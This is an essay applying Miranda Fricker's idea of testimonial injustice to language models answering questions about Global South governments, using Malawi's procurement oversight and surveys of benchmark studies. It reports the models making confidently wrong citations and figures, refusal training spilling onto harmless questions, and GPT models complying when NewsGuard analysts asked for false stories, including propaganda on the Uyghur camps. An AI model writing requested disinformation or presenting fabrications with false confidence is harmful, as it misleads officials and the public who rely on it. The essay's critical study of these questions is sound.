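# Testimonial injustice and language models as policy advisers: does a credibility deficit for Global South sources explain weaker answers about developing countries?

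## What testimonial injustice is, and how a language model answers a question about a country

Testimonial injustice is the wrong a speaker suffers when prejudice about who they are leads a hearer to believe them less than they deserve. The philosopher Miranda Fricker gave the idea its name and standard definition in *Testimonial Injustice* (2007), a chapter of a book on knowledge and power. She was thinking of conversations between people, such as a witness addressing a jury. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, may answer questions about the government of poorer countries less often, less accurately or less confidently than questions about richer ones. Fricker's idea suggests one possible reason, which is that sources from the Global South (a loose name for lower-income countries, mostly in Africa, Asia and Latin America) get too little credit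 somewhere in the models' development or use.

A junior official or an aid consultant might ask a language model which body audits public procurement in Malawi. The short answer is the Auditor General, who heads the National Audit Office. National Audit Office Malawi's *NAO-CSO Collaboration Framework* (2025) traces the mandate to section 184 of the Constitution, under which the Auditor General audits and reports on the public accounts. The office's compliance audits check whether transactions, including government purchases, followed the law.

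A fuller answer would also name the Public Procurement and Disposal of Assets Authority (PPDA), which regulates and monitors procurement, and the Anti-Corruption Bureau. Under the Government of Malawi's *Public Procurement and Disposal of Public Assets Act* (2017), the PPDA could review a purchase before, during or after the award of the contract, and the Bureau had to vet single-source purchases, those made without competing bids. A new Act replaced it on 31 March 2025, according to Nation Online's *PPDA moves to curb procurement abuse*, but both bodies still check single-source requests.

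A model can fail here in several ways. It can give a non-answer by refusing, admitting ignorance or offering general remarks about audit institutions in Africa. It can name the PPDA alone, confusing the regulator with the auditor. It can name an office that has since changed its title and powers, such as the Director of Public Procurement. The Government of Malawi's *Public Procurement Act* (2003) made that director the main oversight authority, and the PPDA grew out of the director's office, according to Nation Online's *Public procurement board gets to work*. Or the model can give the right answer with so many warnings that the official looks elsewhere. If such failures are more common for poorer countries than for richer ones, there is an answer gap. But a wrong answer looks much the same whether the model never had the relevant law in its training text, had it and gave it little weight,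 or learned in later training to avoid such questions.

### Fricker's account

Fricker starts from social power, by which she means a capacity to control what other people do that depends on a social setting to make the control possible. A traffic warden uses this power actively when she fines a driver, and passively when the chance of a fine keeps a driver from parking on double yellow lines. Power can also operate without anyone in particular exercising it, as when a social group has gradually stopped voting and its interests cease to matter politically.

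Identity power is power that depends on shared ideas about kinds of people, such as what it means to be a woman, a gentleman or a tradesman. Fricker's first example comes from Anthony Minghella's screenplay of *The Talented Mr Ripley*. Marge Sherwood suspects, correctly, that Tom Ripley has killed her fiancé. Her grounds are good, as McGlynn points out in *Epistemic Injustice*, because she has found the missing man's rings in Ripley's possession and Ripley's story about them is implausible. When she tells the fiancé's father, Herbert Greenleaf, he brushes her off with a remark about female intuition. He may mean it kindly. The stereotype can silence her even if neither of them believes it, because it depends only on both of them knowing it.

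Greenleaf misjudges a speaker's credibility. Anyone listening to a stranger has to estimate, usually within seconds, whether the speaker is competent on the matter and sincere, so hearers rely on stereotypes. Fricker uses the word neutrally, to mean a widespread association between a social group and some attribute. A stereotype can be accurate and favourable, like the idea that family doctors know about illness. The hearer's duty is to give the speaker as much belief as the evidence of their truthfulness supports.

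A stereotype becomes a prejudice when the person who holds it resists counter-evidence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* retells a case that Fricker borrows from the philosopher Nomy Arpaly. Solomon grows up in a small rural community that teaches him that women are poor abstract thinkers, and he meets nobody who would show him otherwise. His belief is false, but he is not irrational to hold it. If he still holds it after studying at university beside women who are plainly good at abstract thought, he is prejudiced. Fricker adds a moral condition for the kind of prejudice that concerns her most. McWilliams, in *Testimonial Injustice and the Nature of Epistemic Injustice*, quotes her as tracing the resistance to "some ethically bad affective investment", which roughly means that the hearer's feelings about the group make the evidence unwelcome.

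This rules out many mistakes. Fricker imagines an ethicist talking to a fellow ethicist who works in a medical department. She takes him for a medic because a website listed him under medical sciences, so when he criticises a position in her field, she gives his view less weight than she would give another ethicist's. He suffers a credibility deficit, which means he is believed less than he deserves, but Fricker does not count this as testimonial injustice, even if the mistake came from a hopelessly careless web search. Similarly, if a model underrated a Malawian audit report because the file had lost its title page on the way into the training data, the report would seem to suffer a credibility deficit without testimonial injustice.

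Fricker also discusses the trial of Tom Robinson in Harper Lee's *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Robinson, a young black man in Alabama in 1935, is charged with raping a white girl, Mayella Ewell. His lawyer shows that whoever beat her led with the left fist, and Robinson's left arm has been disabled since a machinery accident in his boyhood. The all-white jury convicts him anyway. Fricker insists that the jurors sincerely find him guilty, because prejudice has distorted their judgement itself. Ten years later, *Evolving Concepts of Epistemic Injustice* (Fricker, 2017) made this sincerity part of the definition of testimonial injustice. By that definition, only Greenleaf does Marge a testimonial injustice. Ripley is engaged in manipulation, because he deliberately encourages Greenleaf's low opinion of her while knowing that she is right.

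By Fricker's definition, a speaker suffers the central case of testimonial injustice exactly when a hearer believes her less than she deserves because of identity prejudice, a prejudgement about people of her social type that resists counter-evidence. Fricker calls the central case systematic, because prejudices about race, gender or class affect a person in court, at school, at work and at the polling station. An incidental testimonial injustice is confined to one area of life. For example, journal referees with a dogmatic dislike of one research method will give too little credit to researchers who use it, which can damage their careers but does not expose them to legal or political injustice as well. Fricker counts writing as testimony here, so readers can give a printed audit report too little credit, just as hearers can with a witness. Even an identity prejudice can be incidental, as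 when scientists at a conference dismiss philosophers of science as out of touch. McGlynn observes that most later writers have missed how broad Fricker's general definition is, since it requires only prejudice of some kind, while the central case requires identity prejudice.

Prejudice against a country's institutions could cause either systematic or incidental injustice. The injustice would be systematic if the prejudice that made Malawian documents seem less credible also kept Malawians from getting loans, visas and jobs. It would be incidental if the prejudice affected only how software ranks files, however much that harmed the people who needed them.

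Prejudice can also give a speaker a credibility excess, meaning that people believe them more than they should. Fricker does not count any single instance of this as testimonial injustice, because overrating speakers does not insult them as knowers. She allows, however, that a lifetime of it could leave a member of a ruling elite too closed-minded to learn. She also denies that credibility must be shared out like wealth, because believing one speaker does not normally require believing another less. Her own courtroom example strains this claim, because she describes the trial as a zero-sum contest between Robinson's word and Mayella's, where an excess for one witness is a deficit for the other.

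Hermeneutical injustice is a separate wrong, in which shared concepts do not fit a group's experience because the group has had little say in forming them. Before the phrase "sexual harassment" existed, women struggled to explain to others, or to themselves, what was happening to them at work, and even an unprejudiced listener could have failed to understand. Fricker now also distinguishes distributive epistemic injustice, in which someone gets less than a fair share of a good such as education or expert advice. An official in Lilongwe who gets worse answers than a counterpart in London might have grounds to complain of distributive injustice even if no one had been disbelieved.

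Others described people losing their voice in this way before Fricker did. McWilliams points to Sojourner Truth, speaking on black women's rights in 1867, and to writers on colonialism such as Michelle Cliff and Gayatri Spivak, who described how colonial rule kept its subjects from speaking for themselves.

### How a model arrives at an answer

Developers begin by collecting text, mostly by copying public web pages in bulk and adding books, papers and computer code. Software then removes duplicates, sorts pages by language and discards those that score low for quality. The score often measures how closely a page resembles text that the developers already regard as good. An audit report that exists only as a scanned image may yield no usable text. Text that passes these filters can also be misleading. The online copies of Malawi's 2003 and 2017 procurement Acts both carry the heading "latest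 version of this Act", although newer law has made both out of date. Philosophers use the term pre-emptive testimonial injustice for cases where nobody collects a group's testimony because of prejudice.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict this text. At each point in a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually comes next. This is about 0.1 when *p* is 0.9 and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. Training software then adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to lower the average penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The model's stored knowledge is whatever it can recall afterwards without being given a document.

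Pretraining favours what the text repeats. Good predictions about American oversight bodies lower the penalty in far more passages than good predictions about Malawian ones. If most passages on Malawian procurement date from before 2017, the model is most likely to name the old director's office. Nobody checks during pretraining whether a particular source deserves belief. But a letterhead or a newspaper's name is part of the text, so the model can learn to continue a passage differently depending on which one appears at the top.

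After pretraining, a language model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good replies. People or other models then compare candidate replies, and more training makes the preferred kind more likely. The model's tendency to decline questions comes largely from this stage. If developers reward admitting ignorance over guessing wrong, the model will hedge more where its stored knowledge is thin. If they reward refusals on sensitive subjects, the refusals can spread to harmless questions that use similar words. For example, a question about who audits government contracts shares many words with one about corruption.

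When somebody asks a question, many chatbots turn it into a search, retrieve a handful of documents and give the model passages from them along with the question. Retrieval is the only way for the model to get information about recent matters. For example, *PPDA moves to enhancee- procurement transition* (Mtemang’ombe, 2026) reported on 24 November that electronic procurement would become mandatory in Malawi on 1 December, amid worries about internet connections and technical capacity. A model whose training text ended the summer before cannot have that report in its stored knowledge.

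A model most resembles Fricker's hearer when it retrieves documents, whether or not a system without a mind can hold a prejudice. It has a text with a named author, and its answer can rely on that text heavily or hardly at all. Credibility is also scarce in retrieval, although Fricker says it usually is not. If a search returns five documents and foreign lenders and consultancies wrote four of them, only one place is left for the National Audit Office, and ranking another foreign report too highly would fill it.

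### Subject, source and asker

A country can matter to this process as the subject of the question, the origin of a source, or the home of the person asking. These are often the same country, as when a Malawian official asks about Malawi and the best document is Malawian. But they can easily differ, and even the origin of a single source can be hard to determine. Malawi's National Audit Office produced its collaboration framework with help from an international body that supports audit institutions and with money from the French foreign ministry. In June 2026, allAfrica's *Malawi* (2026) carried a *Nyasa Times* story that the Auditor General had found more than 158 billion kwacha in financial irregularities across public institutions. allAfrica lists the *Nyasa Times* under Leeds, in England, so the source of this story about Malawi is Malawian or British, depending on whether one counts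 the auditor or the newspaper's address.

The subject, the source and the asker each need a separate test. To test the subject, a researcher can ask the same question about Malawi and about Denmark and score both answers against the facts. To test the source, the researcher can keep a text fixed and change only its stated author or origin. This is a source swap, and any drop it causes in the weight the model gives the text is a source discount. To test the asker, the researcher can keep the question and the documents the same and change only the details about the person asking, such as a stated home country.

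A result from one test does not carry over to the others. Suppose a model does badly on Malawi and well on Denmark. Its training text may have included almost no Malawian writing, leaving no Malawian testimony to discount, or the model may have absorbed the errors of foreign reports about Malawi. Now suppose that, in a source swap, the model gives a paragraph less weight when it carries a Malawian letterhead. The same model could still answer questions about Malawi accurately if foreign documents had supplied the facts, and the discount would not lower its score. If an analyst in London gets a fuller reply than an official in Lilongwe to an identical question about Malawi, the difference is not evidence of how the model treats the subject or the source, because both were the same in the two conversations.

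The source, the asker and the subject can also be wronged in different ways. Fricker's central case concerns the source, who is the one testifying. An asker does not testify in the strict sense, but McWilliams recounts Christopher Hookway's argument that prejudice also wrongs people when it keeps others from taking their questions and suggestions seriously. Fricker agreed and extended her term to cover such cases. For the subject, the closest match in McWilliams's survey is Emmalon Davis's content-based testimonial injustice, in which hearers are prejudiced against content they associate with a social group. A low score on questions about Malawi does not by itself establish any of these wrongs, because missing text could produce the same score even if the model gave every Malawian source the credibility it deserved and treated all askers alike.

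## What has been measured about answers on poorer countries

Researchers have asked language models about birth rates, customs rules, data-protection law and the quality of democracy in countries around the world. Several found worse answers for poorer countries, but they did not all define "worse" the same way, and some results that seem to show a gap in answer quality are weak evidence for one.

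### Errors, non-answers, hedges and confident falsehoods

A model's failures on a question like the one about Malawi's procurement auditor fall into four kinds: errors, non-answers, hedges (answers marked as doubtful) and confident falsehoods (errors with no sign of doubt).

Confident falsehoods are the most dangerous of these because nothing prompts the reader to look further. They are common with figures. In *StatGPT*, International Monetary Fund staff tested chatbots on official statistics and reported that they "frequently provide dangerously 'reasonable' but incorrect figures" (Boukherouaa, Danforth and Harikrishnan, 2026).

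A non-answer rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the questions the model could have answered correctly. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of whether models decline questions they cannot answer, treats declining as correct when the answer is unknown or lies outside the model's knowledge. Suppose a model can correctly answer 30 of 100 questions about Malawi. If it answers those 30 and declines the rest, an official can rely on every answer. If it answers all 100, the non-answer rate falls from 70% to zero, but 70 of the answers are false. If it declines 90, including 20 it could have answered correctly, the official gets only 10 of the 30 correct answers.

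*Regional Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) rates a model as less biased the more often it declines to answer. The study gave ten models 100 forced choices, such as whether to interview a candidate from India or one from the UK, with no information to separate them. The bias score is 10 × (*N* − *U*)/*N*, where *N* is the number of prompts and *U* is the number on which the model declined to choose. In the summer of 2024, GPT-3.5 scored 9.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 2.5. Declining is reasonable here, but a model that always chose the Indian candidate would score 10, and so would one that always chose the British candidate or picked at random. The score therefore cannot show which regions a model favours, and it does not measure accuracy because the questions have no right answers.

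### Hung's two audits

One audit from early 2026 covers nearly every country and seems to show that models go quiet about the poorer ones. Hung (2026), in *Global AI Bias Audit for Technical Governance*, put 1,704 questions to Llama-3 8B, a small model from Meta, during a two-day hackathon. The questions asked for the 2025 value of eight indicators in each of 213 countries and territories. The indicators were:

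- the computing power used to train AI models in the country
- the speed of its fastest AI computing cluster
- its papers in leading AI conferences and journals
- private investment in AI
- AI patents granted
- the size of the AI workforce
- a score for the government's readiness to use AI
- a score for AI infrastructure

In 44.0% of the model's replies, the text said that it did not know the answer. Another 43.8% contained only general text, such as a remark that Afghanistan's technology industry is at an early stage. Only 11.4% gave a number. The remaining 0.7% were objections to the question, such as that Afghanistan is a country and not a computer. Hung concluded that the model's knowledge is concentrated in higher-income regions and that the gaps disproportionately harm the Global South.

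The results do not support that conclusion. Meta released Llama-3 8B in April 2024, so its training text could not have contained figures for 2025. Admitting ignorance was therefore the right reply for every country, and any number was a guess or an old figure. Hung did not check the model's numbers against the audit's dataset, but acknowledges that the model may have lacked recent data. The 20 countries listed in the audit as having the highest "knowledge rate" are therefore the ones for which the model most often gave a number. They include Laos and Madagascar as well as Australia and Spain.

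Hung also lists the 30 countries with the most refusals, but gives no rates by income group. Ten of the 30 are in Sub-Saharan Africa. The World Bank counts 48 countries in that region, a little over a fifth of 213, so a random list of 30 would include about seven of them. The list also includes Bulgaria, Latvia, Cyprus, Brunei, the Cayman Islands and Bermuda, which is one of the richest places in the world. Many of the 30, rich and poor, are small, so the refusals may reflect the model having had less text about small places.

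Angola is on both lists. This can happen because each country had only eight questions. On average, about three and a half of the eight answers were admissions of ignorance and about one gave a number. If every question had the same 11.4% chance of getting a number, about 11 of the 213 countries would get three or more by luck, so a place in the top 20 means very little.

In June 2026, Hung published a larger audit, *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (Hung, 2026), to correct the February study, which Hung called "methodologically flawed". The new audit used 18 indicators and six years between 2010 and 2023, which fall within the models' training periods. It covered four much larger models: Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3. Hung asked each model for 2,990 known values in three phrasings, for a total of 35,880 replies.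 Software counted a reply as accurate if its number was within 10% of the value in the dataset.

| Type of reply | February: Llama-3 8B, values for 2025 | June: four larger models, values for 2010–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Admits ignorance | 44.0% | under 0.1% |
| General text without the figure | 43.8% | 0.4% |
| Gives a number | 11.4%, unchecked | 99.2%: 27.4% accurate, 71.8% not |
| Other | 0.7%, objects to the question | 0.5%, wrong country, year or indicator |

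The two audits used different questions as well as different models, so the fall in non-answers may not be due to the models alone. Still, the June models almost never declined to answer, even though the basic question asked for a number only "if the information is available to you". Hung calls the 71.8% confident fabrication, which is a harsh label because it covers figures that are 11% off as well as figures the model made up.

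The regional result was the opposite of what Hung expected. Accuracy was highest for African countries, at 35.1%, and was 24.4% for European countries. All four models did better on the Global South than on the Global North. Mistral Large 3, the most accurate of them, scored 44.5% on the Global South and 29.7% on the Global North.

Hung does not take this as proof that models know more about poorer countries, and offers two other explanations. The first is that a 10% margin is easier to meet when the true value is small. In the example given, a model answers 40 publications for a country that had 44, but 12,000 for one that had 15,000. This doesn't support the point, because the second answer is also further off in proportion (20% against 9%). The second explanation, that some indicators are zero for many countries, may matter more. One indicator is the number of AI-related bills a country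 enacted into law, which is zero for most countries. A model that always answered "zero" would be right about most of them without knowing anything about them.

Hung's other explanation, that the questions about the Global North were harder, is more convincing. The dataset has figures for training compute and model size almost only for a few countries, mainly the United States, China and other wealthy ones. Questions about these figures were the hardest, and the models got only 1.8% of them right. After Hung adjusted for broad theme, the odds of a wrong figure were still about half as high for African countries as for European ones. But the questions within a theme also varied between countries, so the June audit cannot show which group of countries the models answer more accurately about on comparable questions.

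### Accuracy on official statistics

Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi (2024), in *WorldBench*, avoided this problem by asking for the same figures for each country. They chose 11 World Bank indicators, including population, unemployment, maternal mortality, women's share of parliamentary seats, access to electricity and carbon emissions per person. Each indicator had data for about 200 countries. They put the resulting 2,225 questions to 20 models from 2023, including GPT-4, Gemini and Llama-2.

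The error for each answer is |*a* − *b*| / max(*a*, *b*), where *a* is the model's figure and *b* is the true one. A model that gives 60 when the answer is 100 has an error of 0.4. The average error was 0.316 for North America and 0.461 for Sub-Saharan Africa, about one and a half times as much. By income group, it rose steadily from 0.346 for high-income countries to 0.480 for low-income ones. The 15 countries with the lowest errors were all high-income, and the 15 with the highest were all low-income. In 90% of the models, low-income countries had the largest error of any income group.

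Part of this gap may come from how it is measured. Carbon emissions per person are tiny in the poorest countries, so a model that gives 0.2 tonnes instead of 0.1 has a relative error of 0.5, despite being only a tenth of a tonne out. Almost everyone in a rich country has electricity, so a model that answers "100%" will nearly always be right. But Moayeri and colleagues found regional differences on most of the 11 indicators, and these two effects are unlikely to explain all of them.

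*WorldBench* cannot show whether models decline to answer more often for poorer countries, because the researchers' software extracted a number from 88.9% of replies and left out the rest, including any in which the model declined. The researchers did find confident falsehoods. In 650 replies the model mentioned the World Bank, often as if citing it, but the average error in those replies was 0.465, no lower than in the others. When they tested a model from the company Cohere with and without web retrieval, retrieval reduced the difference in error between its most and least accurate income groups from 0.15 to 0.02.

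Models have improved a great deal since 2023, but the newest evidence still shows a large gap. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 100 questions about population and health, written with native speakers of Nigerian languages. It asked the same questions about Nigeria, the UK and the US, and took the correct answers from official sources. In English, the models averaged 20% for Nigeria, 49% for the UK and 50% for the US. The three strongest (GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6) scored between 66% and 79% on the two rich countries but only 28% or 29% on Nigeria. Language made a smaller difference. Asking in Yorùbá, the hardest of the four Nigerian languages for the models, lowered the Nigerian average by another 9 points.

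The Nigerian questions are a narrow sample, since 81 of the 100 come from a single survey report whose final version came out in 2025. If a model's training text ended too early, it could not have included that report. Afolabi and colleagues reply that the models did no better on questions from the 2006 census, answering 9.2% correctly, but there were only three such questions.

This objection applies less to the wider test by Afolabi and colleagues. They asked Claude Opus 5 about 120 English questions on each of 54 African countries, and it got 26.0% of the 5,358 statistical questions right. But the test did not include rich countries, so the evidence for a gap still comes from the comparison of three countries. They also told the models to give only the answer, which left no room to hedge, and counted refusals as wrong, so the scores do not separate false answers from non-answers.

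Models also tend to be less accurate about public opinion in poorer countries. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) found larger errors for countries with lower incomes and less internet use. Income accounted for 11% to 27% of the variation in error, depending on the model.

A similar study gives a reason for caution about such patterns. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compared four models' estimates of social norms with people's own ratings. Error fell as a country's level of development rose, with correlations between −0.52 and −0.77. But more developed countries also tended to have more typical norms and ratings that varied more between situations, and both features were associated with smaller errors. Adjusting for them removed most of the link with development,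 and sometimes all of it. Researchers who ask models for official statistics have to rule out the same kind of problem. Asking identical questions about every country does not fully rule it out if the answers are easier to guess for some countries.

### Accuracy on laws and public institutions

An official is more likely to ask about rules and responsibilities than about birth rates. There may be hardly any gap left to explain on basic political facts. In the African test by Afolabi and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 correctly answered 97.7% of 642 political questions about prominent facts such as capitals and leaders. That score may not hold for much more obscure questions, such as who vets single-source purchases in Malawi.

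The broadest test on rules is TradeGov, a set of 4,992 trade questions on 138 countries from Mahajan's 2025 workshop paper, *What Do LLMs Understand About International Trade?* The questions cover import tariffs, customs documents, product standards and similar matters. ChatGPT-4o wrote them from guides that the US government publishes for exporters, then answered them without the guides.

It replied "I don't know" to 16% of the questions and got 84% of the rest right, or about 71% of all the questions. Non-answers and wrong answers were both more common for poorer countries. The correlation with GDP per person was −0.28 for non-answers and 0.345 for accuracy. The correlations were stronger with the Ease of Doing Business Index, a World Bank ranking in which a higher number is worse, at 0.51 for non-answers and −0.586 for accuracy. Mahajan uses the index as a proxy for how well a country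 documents its rules online, although it was designed to measure how easy the rules make it to run a business.

This is the best evidence that a model answers less often about the rules of poorer countries, but it is modest. A correlation of −0.28 means income accounts for only about 8% of the variation between countries in the rate of non-answers. Questions about poorer countries also tended to be more specific (the correlation with GDP per person was −0.376), and specific questions are usually harder than broad ones. The answer key is also American. If a guide is out of date, as the online copies of Malawi's procurement Acts are, a model that gives the current rule gets no credit.

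Tests of newer models on law and administration mostly cover one country or a few rich ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) used 305 multiple-choice questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 90.5% right and the weakest model got 57.7%. The models averaged 81% on labour law but only 71% on administrative law, the area closest to an official's work. These scores do not show whether models answer worse about Colombian law than about a richer country's law, because there is no equivalent test for a richer country.

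Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *CIVI*, tested ten models with web search on 4,097 questions about public services such as health and social protection, but only in the United States, Canada and Australia. Average accuracy fell from 65.6% on federal questions to 56.7% on local ones. The best model reached 78%, while people with a search engine and unlimited time averaged 93% on a sample of the questions. Models therefore struggle with questions about public administration even in rich countries, so a low score on a Malawian district council would be evidence of a gap between rich and poor countries only if models scored higher on a council in, say, Queensland.

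*Place Matters* (2025) found that the rate at which leading models invented legal facts depended on where the law applied, but this does not show that the rate varies with a country's income. None of these studies tested current models on the same public administration questions for countries at every income level, which is the comparison an official or aid agency would most want to see.

### Willingness to answer, and confidence

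Large models rarely decline to answer questions about government. Weidmann, Faulborn and García (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes*, asked two models to rate 171 countries on 54 indicators, such as media bias and the theft of public funds, from V-Dem, a project that collects experts' judgements of democracy. Out of 9,234 questions, Llama-3.1 70B left 45 unanswered and GPT-4o left 5, so any gap between rich and poor countries in how often the models answer must be tiny. In Hung's larger audit, models also left fewer than 1% of questions unanswered.

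These tests gave the models no details about the person asking, so they don't show whether models refuse some users more than others. They also required a score or a figure, and a model might decline more often when someone asks for advice in ordinary conversation. Still, the results make it hard to argue that models in general decline to answer questions about poorer countries. GPT-4o declined 16% of Mahajan's trade questions but almost none of the questions about democracy, so its willingness to answer seems to depend heavily on the task and the instructions.

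The democracy ratings varied more in quality. Weidmann and colleagues found that both models nearly matched the experts on countries where the experts agreed, such as Denmark and Switzerland. Experts disagree more about poorer and less democratic countries. Where they disagreed, as on Rwanda and Libya, GPT-4o tended to give lower democracy ratings than the experts did, and Llama-3.1 higher ones. The researchers call these "differences" rather than errors because nobody knows the true scores. But an official who consulted only one model about a country where experts disagree would get a slanted picture without any warning.

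The clearest measurement of confidence comes from Alrajeh (2026), *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, which asked three freely available models which article of a data-protection law covers a given matter, such as sending data abroad. The laws were the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law. Depending on the model, 94% to 100% of direct questions about the GDPR got the right article. For the Saudi law, only 6.5% to 40% did, and the models gave wrong articles in 60% to 77% of cases. They did equally badly on the Saudi law in Arabic and English.

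The models' stated confidence averaged 0.95 for correct answers and 0.91 for false citations, and it was at least 0.8 for 91% of the false citations. Alrajeh also included trap questions about articles that do not exist, and let the models reply that there was no such article or that they were unsure. They correctly gave one of these replies on 89.3% of the traps about the GDPR, but on only 50.0% of those about the Saudi law, where their knowledge was weaker.

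The study collected only 372 of its 720 planned replies because of limits on free use. It also compares one of the most widely discussed laws in the world with a recent and much less familiar one from Saudi Arabia, which is a high-income country. Models might do just as badly on a little-known law from a small European state. The result shows that models can be confidently wrong about a law they have little information about, but not that this happens more often the poorer a country is.

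Of the three possible gaps, only the one in accuracy is well established, and mainly for official statistics. The evidence that models answer less often about poorer countries comes mostly from one older model and one set of trade questions, and nobody has properly measured how models' confidence varies with a country's income group. An official in Lilongwe who asks a current model for a figure is more likely to get a plausible wrong number than a refusal.

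## The view that models repeat a prejudiced discount on Southern sources

One explanation for the gap in accuracy starts long before anyone trains a model. Editors, scholars and officials in richer countries have often believed people from poorer ones less than they deserved, and their judgements have shaped the written record. A model that learns from this record may repeat those judgements. The argument has five steps:

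1. Prejudice leads readers and institutions to give speakers from the Global South less credibility than they deserve.
2. This credibility deficit affects which Southern texts people publish and cite, which ones developers keep for training, and which ones search tools rank highly.
3. Models learn from the texts that remain, including how those texts treat Southern speakers.
4. Models therefore give Southern testimony too little weight, even if no developer intended it.
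5. Good answers about Southern countries depend on Southern testimony, so those answers are worse.

The last step is plausible for procurement in Malawi, where the best evidence is Malawian law and the Auditor General's reports. It is less obvious for population or unemployment, where the gap is best documented, because the World Bank publishes those figures too. National statistical offices collect most of the numbers, but a model can learn them from a World Bank page.

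*Africa-Papers* (2026), which presents a collection of African scholarship for training models, gives a typical version of the argument. It says that African scholarship makes up under 0.5% of the academic text developers use for pretraining, and that Western web pages mostly show the continent through crises, aid appeals and wars. It concludes that models therefore "fail to internalize African scholars as primary intellectual authorities" in fields such as mathematics. This argument combines two complaints. The first is that African scholarship is scarce, which would leave a model little to learn from whether the cause was prejudice or a lack of money. Only the second describes a discount, because a model trained on Western pages that treat Africans as victims and never as experts could learn to give African scholars less weight even where it has plenty of their work.

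### Amplified testimonial injustice

In *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*, Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024) give the argument a philosophical form, using the term amplified testimonial injustice for cases in which a model "magnifies and produces socially biased viewpoints from its training data". Developers train models on web text that contains prejudice against some groups and far more writing by others. The models then reproduce the dominant groups' accounts for a huge audience, which tends to see a computer's answer as objective. As these accounts spread, they become hard to retract, and people hear less from those the accounts discredit.

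In Fricker's examples, a hearer gives a speaker too little credit. For Kay and colleagues, the injustice also requires a credibility excess, because people must believe the model over the person it contradicts. Suppose a chatbot tells an official in Lilongwe that a ministry followed the procurement rules, but the Auditor General has reported that it did not. The auditor loses credibility if the official trusts the chatbot, but not if the official ignores it and reads the audit, even though the chatbot's answer is equally bad in both cases.

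Kay and colleagues take their main example from NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites. In January 2023 its analysts asked GPT-3.5 to write up 100 false stories, and the model complied with 80. Two months later, GPT-4 complied with all 100. In one reply, written from the viewpoint of the Chinese Communist Party, ChatGPT described the internment camps for Uyghurs as vocational training centres, contradicting extensive eyewitness testimony. Kay and colleagues call this a clear case of a model perpetuating state-sponsored testimonial injustice.

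The example is weaker than that because the analysts had asked for propaganda. The reply shows that the model would follow a harmful instruction, but not whose account it would favor if asked a neutral question about the camps. Kay and colleagues acknowledge that the test was a simulation.

They also describe an experiment by Kazenwadel and Steinert that is closer to how an official might use a model. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 how many people had died in particular airstrikes. For Israeli strikes, the model gave higher figures in Arabic than in Hebrew. For a Turkish strike on alleged Kurdish militants, it gave lower figures on average in Turkish than in Kurmanji, a Kurdish language. Nobody had asked for a biased answer, but the model seems to have repeated the account more common in each language. Kay and colleagues class this as a problem of access to information, however, because the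 answer depends on the language of the person asking. An Arabic speaker would also have got figures closer to the Palestinian account, so the model did not consistently discount one side.

### Fees and reviewers in academic publishing

The second step of the argument is easiest to study in academic publishing, where editors and reviewers record their decisions. Cox (2023), in *Research Outputs as Testimony & the APC as Testimonial Injustice*, looks at article processing charges, the fees that authors pay some journals to make an article free to read. The average fee was $899 in 2020, and *Nature* charges up to $11,000. Cox treats research as a form of expert testimony and argues as follows:

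- Academics use journal rankings to decide which research deserves the most credibility.
- The fees exclude Southern researchers for reasons that have nothing to do with merit.
- If both of these are true, the fees contribute to testimonial injustice.

Cox illustrates this with an invented biologist in Honduras called Gabriela. She wants to publish in a prestigious journal that her colleagues abroad read, but cannot pay the fee. She waits several months for funding, gives up and publishes in a lesser journal that charges nothing. Few researchers in richer countries read the article, and those who do take it less seriously. Many publishers offer waivers or discounts, but some authors do not know about them. Cox quotes Farooq Rathore, a doctor in Pakistan, who says that even a discounted fee of $300 to $800 is more than most authors in poorer countries can afford.

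Cox locates the prejudice in academics' attachment to journal rankings, since a shortage of money is not itself a prejudice. Academics keep using the rankings despite evidence that a few heavily cited articles can inflate a journal's score and that some editors manipulate citations. On this account the prejudice is against low-ranked journals rather than Hondurans, so a Danish biologist in the same journal would face the same discount. Gabriela's case therefore fits Fricker's broad definition, as does that of the referees who dislike a research method, but it does not match Fricker's central case. Cox could reply that the Dane has other ways to avoid the discount, such as finding a co-author whose university will pay, while Gabriela also has to deal with publishers who distrust data from the South.

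It is also unclear how much the fee would affect a language model. If Gabriela's article is free online, a developer can copy it as easily as one from *Nature*. The lower-ranked journal would matter if search tools ranked her article lower, or if other writers cited her findings less, making those findings rarer in the training text. Cox says that indexing tools treat Southern research as second-class, but attributes this mainly to a bias against languages other than English.

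In *Geographical Representation of Author Country Among Peer Reviewers and Publishing Success*, Zumel Dumlao and Teplitskiy measured the effect of nationality by comparing reviewers of the same manuscript, using 204,718 submissions to 60 science and engineering journals between 2018 and 2022. Reviewers from the corresponding author's own country were 4.78 percentage points more likely to recommend something other than rejection. Manuscript quality cannot explain this gap, because both groups reviewed the same manuscripts. Authors from high-income countries were also more likely to get a reviewer from their own country (4.97% of the time, against 2.66% for authors from low- and lower-middle-income countries).

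Together, these two findings suggest only a small disadvantage for Southern authors. The difference in access is 2.31 percentage points, and 4.78% of that is about 0.11 points, or one extra favourable review in roughly 900. American authors have a larger advantage. They got a reviewer from their own country 30.27% of the time and, by the same rough calculation, gain about 1.3 points over authors from the poorest group.

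The pattern also does not look much like prejudice against the South. Reviewers from countries at every income level favoured authors from their own country, and the authors most likely to get a compatriot as a reviewer were American, followed by Chinese and Indian. This helps authors from countries with many reviewers, so it puts Malawians at a disadvantage but not Indians. The study also cannot show whether foreign reviewers are too harsh or compatriots too generous. If compatriots are too generous, the problem is a credibility excess for some authors rather than a deficit for the rest.

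### How developers choose training text

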